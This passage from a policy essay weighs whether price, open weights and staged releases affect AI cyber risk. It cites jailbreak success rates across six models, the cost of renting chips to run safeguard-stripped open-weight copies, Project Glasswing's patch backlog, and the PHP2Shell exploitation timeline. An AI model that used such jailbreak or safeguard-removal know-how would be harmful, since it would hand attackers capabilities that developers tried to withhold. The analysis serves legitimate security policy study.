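Comparing Chinese open models with each other holds openness and nationality constant. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 blocked more sensitive biology questions than the others, including DeepSeek's V4, and was probably harder to hijack with planted instructions. It also cost far more to run than V4-Pro, according to AISI's figures. This fits the price explanation, but a handful of companies is very little evidence.

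GLM-5.3 is not especially cheap per finished task. Each flaw that A Security confirmed with the model cost $10.49, slightly more than the $9.54 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 13 times the $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These figures exclude part of the cost of a full scan, and A Security calculated the GLM-5.3 figure from official token prices but the other two from actual spending. Even so, they make it hard to argue that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak because Z.ai charges too little to afford better ones.

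Some expensive closed models have also done badly against jailbreaks. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak to test six models on the same 50 harmful prompts (*Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*).

| Model | Developer | Weights | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 100% |
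| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 26% |

All six models are obsolete, but comparing them still helps to explain why some failed more often than others. Meta's open model did almost as badly as DeepSeek's, so the weakness is not specific to Chinese companies. GPT-4o failed more than twice as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the difference in price, $10 versus $15 per million output tokens, is too small to explain that. The companies' different priorities are a more likely reason. OpenAI also made o1-preview, the most resistant of the six, so priorities can change from one model to the next within a company.

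National rules also affect which safeguards low-cost providers use. A 2024 Chinese technical standard, TC260-003, calls for public AI services to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions about forbidden content, much of it political. DeepSeek filters political content on its own chatbot while charging some of the lowest prices in the market, so a provider can evidently keep its prices low and still run a filter that its government requires.

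The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the open releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent. If the committee is right, Chinese developers would give up control of their models even if they had comfortable profits. But the committee is making a political case, and Meta had commercial reasons to publish Llama. The committee also lists cost among the main reasons American companies adopt these models, which suggests that many buyers place little value on safeguards that mainly protect other people.

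Publishing the weights probably accounts for most of the difference in these tests, because it removes every safeguard except those built into the weights themselves. How well a company builds those safeguards depends partly on its priorities and the rules it operates under. Price may have an indirect effect, since publishing the weights is one way for a less well-known company to win users from established rivals.

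### Z.ai's precautions with GLM-5.3

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights shows that a low-cost developer may take precautions that price pressure would not encourage. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying a release.

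CNA reports that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme. Axios describes a tiered scheme in which selected security partners would use the model in controlled environments.

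The training is the only one of these measures that protects a downloaded copy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model under an MIT licence, which lets people modify and resell it freely. The article contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

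Z.ai's stated reason for publishing the model had little to do with price. It argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to a few closed providers. The two-week delay let Z.ai's partners test the model before attackers could download it, but it did not make the released model hard to misuse, as later results from Irregular and Anthropic show.

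### Companies that host open models

Price competition is most likely to weaken safeguards at third-party hosts. Several hosts can sell access to identical weights, so they compete mainly on price, speed and reliability. If one host refuses a customer, the customer can get the same model from another. A host that adds a misuse classifier has higher costs and refuses more requests than rivals without one.

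When many companies host the same model, the least careful one determines who can get access. Suppose that 20 companies host a model and each has a 90% chance of applying adequate checks, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails to do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A rule that bound every host would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but hosts abroad might ignore it. Thresholds based on training computation are aimed at developers rather than hosts.

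Checks at hosts are still useful because the best open models are too large for most people's own machines. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. According to Tom's Hardware, running an altered copy at a workable speed takes enormous computing power.

However, an attacker can rent that power. The chips for Anthropic's alteration cost about $2 each per hour, so eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would cost $16 an hour. That would deter a casual user but not a gang that expects to steal much more. Setting up the chips also takes some skill. Careful hosts therefore mostly stop or slow down people with little money or expertise, who also gain the most new ability from a cheap model.

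Hosts that keep records can also help investigators after an attack. But the House Homeland Security Committee found that much American use of Chinese open models is hard to track, even though legitimate companies have no reason to hide their use.

Testing the same weights at several hosts that charge different prices would show much more directly whether low prices go with weak safeguards. The model, its developer and its openness would be constant, so any differences in safeguards would come from the hosts' choices. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

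### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this in biology with 6.9-billion-parameter models. The researchers removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, trained models from scratch on the rest, and compared them with a model trained on all the data. The models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and performed about as well on unrelated tasks.

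The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed material when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after the main training failed more than ten times sooner. This resistance does not depend on a host's cooperation, so it remains even in a copy on a private machine.

Filtering is also more economical than a classifier. It took less than 1% of the computation for training. The developer pays for it only once, so the cost per token falls as people use the model more, and a host cannot save money by leaving the safeguard out. The developer may lose some customers in biology, though, if the filter also removes knowledge that legitimate researchers need.

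Filtering has limits even in biology. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find the information its developer had filtered out. The study's models were also much smaller than GLM-5.3, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science. Finally, 300 million tokens is a modest amount of extra training for a well-funded group.

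Filtering the initial training data suits cyber security less well than biology. Much of the most dangerous biological knowledge is in a fairly small specialist literature, which a developer can remove without losing much else, but hacking relies on general knowledge of how programs work, which a model also needs to write and repair software. A filter could remove published exploits, but a good programming model might still find a flaw in code that a user shows it. Filtering also would not stop a model from learning skills through later practice, as GLM-5.3 did. A developer could not leave out programming practice without making the model worse at the work most customers pay for.

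## Whether temporary restrictions buy useful time

A developer that cannot keep hacking skills out of its model can still choose who gets the model first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which is the best test so far of whether a head start of a few months makes software safer.

### What makes a month useful

A delay is worth only as much as the extra work that defenders do during it. For software flaws, the benefit is roughly

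*n* × *q* × *D*,

where *n* is the number of flaws that defenders fix because of the head start, *q* is the chance that attackers would otherwise have used a given flaw, and *D* is the average damage from a flaw that they use. If the head start leads to 1,000 extra fixes, attackers would have used one flaw in 200, and each of those would have cost its victims $20 million, the delay is worth $100 million.

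Only fixes that would not have happened without the restriction count towards *n*. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, software companies could also have used the model to search their own code, and they would have fixed some of the same flaws. Attackers don't use every flaw they find, because a stolen password is often easier, so *q* is lower than the chance that they find a flaw.

Extending a delay brings defenders closer to ending the danger only if they fix flaws faster than new models reveal them. Suppose models reveal 100 flaws a week and defenders fix 20. After 20 weeks, defenders have fixed 400 flaws and 1,600 remain unfixed. The 400 fixes still help, but the backlog would be larger after another month.

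### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited access to participants in a programme for securing important software. *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

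Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

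Independent figures also suggest that defenders did more than they otherwise would have. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations made public. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The prediction may still prove right, since it was about many companies and Z.ai is only one, but anyone who planned on having six months had about half that. The first partners had a head start of about 20 weeks, and those who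 joined in June had about 12.

### More flaws found than fixed

Nobody appears to have published how many of the partners' 10,000 vulnerabilities have patches. Better data exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself, reporting the flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. The table uses counts from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) for May and from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) for November. The counts cover flaws of every severity, including some that other Claude models found.

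| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week over this period, and at that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some will turn out to be false alarms. But a patch protects users only after they install it.

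Progress on the most serious flaws was also slow. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw, and that it may have missed some patches. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

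By early September, shortly after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the dashboard listed 421 patches (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). That was 1.6% of the 26,153 possible flaws Anthropic's models had found by then. The restriction had therefore in effect ended with almost all of the open-source work still to do.

The maintainers mainly lacked people with time to check and fix flaws, rather than computing power. Yet Anthropic offered $100 million in credits, 25 times as much as it offered in donations. Finding a flaw worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars, Help Net Security reports. At $3,000 each, the credits would pay for finding about 33,000 such flaws, five times as many as the outside firms had checked by November. Anthropic said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

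The model's severity ratings made the queue harder to manage. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In one case, Mythos Preview gave its highest rating to a flaw that an attacker could exploit only with an already privileged internal credential. A maintainer who handled the reports in order of the model's ratings would have spent time on minor flaws before reaching more serious ones.

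VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, based on the individual entries that Anthropic marks as fixed in its public ledger. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and is critical of the project, but Anthropic's two sets of figures do disagree. The ledger is probably incomplete, since VulnCheck traced 442 official vulnerability records to Anthropic. Even by the higher count, fixes fell far behind discoveries.

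Companies repair their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, business customers used the tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available, so some of the fastest patching during the restriction did not depend on access to the restricted model.

### Defenders left outside

About 200 organisations had joined Glasswing by June, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the programme had reached one in a thousand. This ratio somewhat understates the programme's reach, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

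Some people outside the programme also learned about flaws later than they could have, because partners at first had to keep their findings within it. Anthropic relaxed this rule in May. Partners could then share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). Financial regulators had pressed for the change because the programme excluded most of them, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

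A restriction also gives power to whoever decides who gets access. Anthropic chose which companies could secure their products first, and its partners included cloud and security companies that compete with firms it left out. No evidence has emerged that a partner used its access against a rival, but the advantage of having access grows the longer a restriction lasts.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If so, part of the delay would have happened without the safety policy, and the benefits and drawbacks of that part are not effects of the policy.

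Defenders without access to Mythos Preview could still use the time to improve their security. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could exploit systems with weak security, and it recommended regular updates, strict access controls and good logging, none of which requires an advanced model. For organisations outside the programme, this warning may have been more useful than access to the model, provided they acted on it.

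### Daybreak and the export-control directive

OpenAI also gives selected users more access to its models' hacking skills through its Daybreak programme. Epoch AI counts Daybreak, along with Anthropic's credits, as part of a sharp rise in spending on finding flaws. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to widen access and loosen cyber safeguards through Daybreak. Arrangements like this hurt defenders less than withholding a model completely, because the developer can admit more defenders as it learns whom to trust.

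By June, Anthropic was no longer the only company with a restricted model at this level. OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and it outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, Axios reported. A second supplier gives defenders another place to apply for access, but it also gives an attacker with a false identity another chance to obtain it.

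The US government then imposed a much blunter restriction. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and released Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to vetted defenders. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. Three days after the release, the government used its export-control powers to withdraw the technology. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls this the first government recall of a frontier cyber model already in use.

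A government directive blocked foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). The government later lifted the directive.

The directive was poorly designed for buying useful time. It took Fable 5 away from attackers and defenders alike, whereas Glasswing gave defenders a tool that attackers lacked. The directive could still have helped if Fable 5's safeguards were so weak that attackers gained more from the model than defenders did, but nobody has published evidence of that. The suspension also made customers doubt the reliability of American AI services and gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 a chance to attract them. A restriction that moves customers to open models may strengthen the suppliers that governments are least able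 to control.

A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should put less effort into export bans and guardrails and more into securing their own and companies' systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Glasswing partly avoided this choice by using a restriction to give defenders time, but its backlog suggests that the security work needed more attention than it got.

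### Finding a flaw when someone shows you the code

Restricting Mythos Preview protected little if attackers could already do the same things with other models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* says the security community disagrees mainly about whether they could. Two companies tested this soon after the announcement, using vulnerabilities that Anthropic had described publicly.

The security company AISLE gave eight models the function containing a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. All eight spotted the flaw and called it critical, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Their results differed on a flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One open model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the full published attack and a fix, while another declared the code safe.

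Vidoc Security tested two larger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with an open-source coding tool. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models found, in all three runs, a flaw in how the cryptography library Botan checks certificates, but neither fully understood a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL. The tests cost under $30 per file.

The researchers chose the code for these tests, so the tests leave out most of the search. Someone looking for an unknown flaw also has to examine a lot of safe code, so false alarms matter as much as correct answers. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which contain a serious flaw. The table compares three models that each flag all five, assuming a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm.

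| Share of safe functions wrongly flagged | Alarms | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 5,000 | 1,250 hours |
| 10% | About 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 1% | About 105 | 26 hours |

All three models get full marks if a researcher shows them only the five flawed functions. AISLE's later tests suggest that the difference is real. When its founder, Stanislav Fort, showed models the repaired FreeBSD code, three of them invented a reason in every run why it was still vulnerable. Only GPT-OSS-120b reliably recognised the fix, though one other model had limited success.

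Fort takes this as support for his view that the system around the model matters most, because it can check findings and discard false alarms. AISLE says it has also reported new vulnerabilities, 15 in OpenSSL and five in curl, in a search it began in mid-2025. Both pieces of software had already been heavily examined. AISLE sells this kind of work, but real discoveries are much better evidence that older models could find serious flaws than a test on selected code is.

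Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners on the code. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

An attacker does know where to look once a patch is published, because the patch shows which code has changed. The attacker can study that code and target people who have not installed the fix. The hard part is writing the exploit, and Mythos Preview was much stronger at that. Anthropic reported that the model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into exploits within hours for about $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

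### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

In June, Epoch AI asked whether Mythos Preview's abilities were overhyped. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, which mostly test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the early comparisons that found the two models equal had used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview, or tests too easy to reveal a difference.

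In one of its own tests, Anthropic gave each model five attempts to exploit each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced an exploit that could run any code in 181 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 did so in two. The models started from crashes that someone had already found, Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's defences, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

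Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Discoveries rose sharply once partners had the model, but so did spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and denies that Mythos finds more flaws than other models. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by building an exploit. That could matter a lot, because so few people are available to check findings.

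The restriction therefore mostly denied attackers help with writing exploits. Defenders mostly used the model to find flaws, which older models could partly do too. Anthropic could have paid for a large search with its public models and got some of the same fixes without restricting anything. But fewer companies would probably have joined without the alarm over a new and unusually capable model. Anthropic says the project prompted many other organisations to check their own code with generally available models.

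If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, a model of its ability would normally have appeared around November 2026. In that case, restricting it from April mostly kept attackers from benefiting early, rather than putting them behind the trend. GLM-5.3 ended much of that protection in August.

### Lambert's argument and its revision

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in October that an accidental open-weight release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine". He thought it would have led to more security incidents, but by accelerating existing risks rather than creating a new kind. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which in his view had reached the same level. More than a month after its weights were released, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

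He was responding to warnings like one from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin puts the odds at 50/50 that its abilities had been overstated.

The comparison with GLM-5.3 has a serious weakness because Glasswing partners had been finding and fixing vulnerabilities in their software for more than four months by the time the model's weights were released. A calm September could mean that the model was never very dangerous or that the head start had worked, so it cannot show what would have happened if attackers had gained the same capability in April, when defenders had just begun.

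The patch figures partly support his argument. In September, most of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software were still available to anyone with GLM-5.3, so an attacker could have caused a disaster if those flaws were enough to cause one. However, partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft may have fixed the flaws that mattered most, in browsers and operating systems that billions of people use, though it is hard to tell without their patch figures.

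A month is also a short time to judge by, because attackers need time to learn a new model and build tools around it, and victims often discover a break-in much later. Soon after Lambert made his argument, a wave of critical flaw disclosures, including the PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell, led some people to speak of a "Black October".

At the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. He still thought people were good at muddling through and that a software flaw alone does little harm. To exploit a flaw in Firefox, for instance, an attacker also has to get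 victims to visit a malicious website.

With this revision, both sides expect more attacks and a costly repair effort, but they still disagree about how bad things will get before the repairs are finished. A restriction could be worthwhile even if Lambert was right in October, because a temporary rise in attacks is worth preventing whether or not it threatens collapse.

### Which flaws attackers would have used

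Estimating what the restriction achieved requires knowing whether attackers with an unrestricted Mythos Preview would have found each flaw that defenders fixed, how soon, and whether they would have used it before the fix reached users. Counts of discovered flaws don't include this information.

The only direct figure on exploitation comes from VulnCheck. Of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two, or 0.45%. At that rate, they would have exploited about 45 of the partners' 10,000. That estimate could be far too low, because the 442 had become public through a process that gives owners time to prepare a fix, and because some attacks go unnoticed. It could also be too high, since public reports may have shown attackers where to look. The number of flaws exploited is also a poor measure of the damage.

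Many attackers would also not have needed a new flaw. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, and that AI agents that help with many tasks could change it more than agents that excel at one. If he is right, withholding the model that writes the best exploits prevents less crime than one would expect from the benchmarks. Withholding it matters more for the smaller group of attackers whose targets have already fixed their easily exploited weaknesses.

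Anthropic will shorten its deadline for publishing serious flaws from 90 days to 30 for reports sent from January 2027, because different searches increasingly find the same flaws (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). Garrity also found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders find the same flaws within months, attackers with similar models probably can too, which makes early fixes more valuable.

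Duplicate entries in Anthropic's ledger grew from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so these entries show only that its models kept finding the same flaws. VulnCheck appears to be mistaken in reading the growth as further evidence that others were finding flaws before Anthropic did.

Nobody has published the most useful number, which is the share of the flaws found by attackers that defenders also find. Suppose attackers find 200 flaws in a set of programs and defenders already know about 50 of them, an overlap of 25%. If maintainers have patched 12% of the known flaws, as in November's open-source figures, the head start has eliminated about six of the attackers' 200 flaws, or 3%. With an overlap of 90% and a patch rate of 80%, it would have eliminated 144, or 72%. The same restriction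 could therefore be almost worthless or highly effective, depending on these two rates, which vary by type of software.

Researchers could estimate the overlap by giving GLM-5.3 the April versions of programs that Mythos Preview had searched, with no hints and a fixed budget, and counting how many of the same flaws it finds. They would have to exclude flaws that might have been described in the model's training data. No one appears to have run such a test.

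Real attacks will partly show whether temporary restrictions buy useful time. Anthropic keeps a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the flaw's details and the date Anthropic recorded them, and the company reveals the details later. When investigators find that attackers used an unknown flaw, they will eventually be able to check whether Anthropic already knew about it and whether the maintainer had received a report in time to fix it.

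## Whether society has adapted by the time a capability is cheap

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" to mean reducing the expected harm from AI capabilities without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. For example, a patch that reaches users in time makes an attacker's capability less harmful. The paper argues that society will have to rely more on adaptation as falling costs make controls on developers less practical.

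### Where adaptation can act

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, and people gain access to it. Someone then uses it in a harmful way, the use achieves its first aim (the initial harm), and wider losses follow (the impact). Access controls and safeguards act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three:

- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive.
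- Defence makes it less likely that the use causes the initial harm.
- Remedy limits the losses that follow.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. If the target is a power grid, the use is the attempt to break into its control systems, the initial harm is a blackout, and the impact includes deaths in hospitals that lose power. International agreements on prosecuting attackers are a form of avoidance. Finding and patching flaws in the grid's software is defence. Backup generators and drills for restarting the grid are remedies.

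In the earlier formula for expected harm, *H* = *N* × *s* × *m* × *p* × *D*, avoidance lowers the share of people who attack (*s*) and how often they try (*m*), defence lowers their chance of success (*p*), and remedy lowers the damage (*D*). Suppose the group has a 20% chance of attacking in a given year, a 10% chance of succeeding if it does, and would cause $5 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, and halving all three numbers cuts it to $12.5 million. Several mediocre measures can therefore together provide good protection. Avoidance may contribute least in this case, because terrorist groups tend to fear retaliation less than states do.

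Society takes time to adapt because somebody has to notice the danger, choose a response and put it into practice. The last step can be very slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood.

### Why an old capability can look harmless

Sceptics often point to past alarms about AI that came to nothing. A capability that once worried people might look harmless later for any of three reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

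| Explanation | Evidence one would expect |
|---|---|
| Society adapted | Protected targets escape harm, but similar unprotected ones do not |
| People overestimated the danger | Unprotected targets suffer little, although many people have the capability |
| The harm occurred and became normal | Losses rise and stay high, but people stop paying attention |

Society can adapt to a danger and still tolerate much of the harm it causes. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of adaptations such as speed limits and safety campaigns. But over a million people worldwide still die on the roads every year, and few governments treat this as an emergency.

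The right response to the next alarm depends on why earlier ones faded. If they faded because society adapted, it will need to make a similar effort again. If people had overestimated the danger, less effort might be enough. If people got used to the harm, the lack of alarm is not evidence of safety.

### GPT-2

The standard example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, so it published only a much smaller version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this approach, known as staged release, because it gives society time to adapt.

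OpenAI's restriction on the full GPT-2 stopped working before the release schedule ended. In August, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of computing. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Adaptation explains little of this. OpenAI had built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but such detectors never became reliable enough to keep machine-written text off the internet. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew a later detector because it was too inaccurate.

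Overestimation fits GPT-2 better, though the model was of some use to manipulators. In 2019, Harvard student Max Weiss used it to write 1,001 public comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a government website. They made up more than half of the comments, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. But people were already faking comments on a far larger scale without a language model. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on US internet rules in 2017 were fake. GPT-2 therefore added little to the tools manipulators already had.

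The third explanation fits the broader fear. Machine-written spam, fake reviews and junk news sites are now common, and most people have got used to them. But models much better than GPT-2 wrote most of this material, so it is not evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. By 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model of GPT-2's size and ability for $672, but nobody had much reason to misuse one when better models were free. It is therefore hard to tell how much harm GPT-2's level of ability would have done by itself.

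GPT-2 is also a weak precedent for hacking risks. OpenAI mostly inferred the danger from how convincing the text looked, whereas Anthropic had working exploits when it restricted Mythos Preview.

### A flaw that seemed impractical for 22 years

PHP2Shell is a better test of adaptation, because researchers can count vulnerable servers. It consists of the two PHP flaws that led to the emergency fix of October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), when PHP runs out of memory mid-request, it jumps straight to cleaning up and treats half-built data as complete. An attacker who arranges that data in the right way can run code on the server.

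The idea for the attack dates from 2004, according to computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan, and was long dismissed as too hard to exploit. PHP's maintainers learned of the problem in 2024 and did not think it urgent. They had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and they debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The experts had underestimated the danger, or at least had not foreseen that AI would make the attack practical.

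The timeline below combines Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* and @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). A honeypot is a decoy server that records attacks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz find the flaws with the help of AI |
| 17 October | An Amazon honeypot records an attempt to exploit them |
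| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks, and Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |
| 24 October | Attackers succeed against a honeypot, the first confirmed success |
| 26 October | The security firm Dream reports breaches of 25 real devices |

Amazon does not know how the attacker of 17 October learned of the flaws, but they were hard to keep secret. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard helped test the fixes, said in a statement reproduced by thezvi (2026) that he first heard only that something was coming in PHP. That night, his team found the same problem by asking a frontier model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP".

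From 21 October, attackers could study the fix and target machines that had not yet received it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines.

Many organisations avoided the risk by shutting down their sites until they could install the fix. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, they included London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia. Australia's cyber security agency took down the website that carried its advice. Shutting down was a fast and effective defence, but it left users without the services, and few organisations could do it every month.

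### Three hours or three months

Prepared owners could patch quickly. Webglobe, a hosting company with 1,200 servers, updated the versions of PHP that still receive official support in about three hours, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*. That evening it began updating older versions with fixes by a volunteer, Ondřej Surý. It had to write its own fixes for the oldest versions, which took all of the next day.

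The internet as a whole was much slower to update. Censys found that after nearly a week, only about a quarter of the PHP services that reveal their version were running a fixed one, and 32.5 million were not (Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026)). Owners had updated roughly 4.3 million services on each of the first two days after the release. By 26 October, the rate had fallen to about 346,000 a day, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. Even if it had fallen no further, updating the rest would have taken about three months. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched on 19 November.

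Old PHP versions were the main obstacle to patching. Of the 43 million services whose PHP version was visible, about 24 million ran 8.1 or older. The PHP project published ready-made fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. For 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 it provided corrected source code, which someone still had to turn into working software. Three quarters of services on the newest version, 8.5, had the fix within a week.

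Censys probably overstates the problem, because many Linux distributors add security fixes without changing the version number. Wiz saw a faster response. Hacktron's review of the October incidents reports that the number of vulnerable machines in Wiz's data fell by about 67% in the first week, although nearly half of the affected organisations were still vulnerable. Wiz sells cloud security, so its data may overrepresent organisations with staff to install patches.

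### Millions of attempts and few known break-ins

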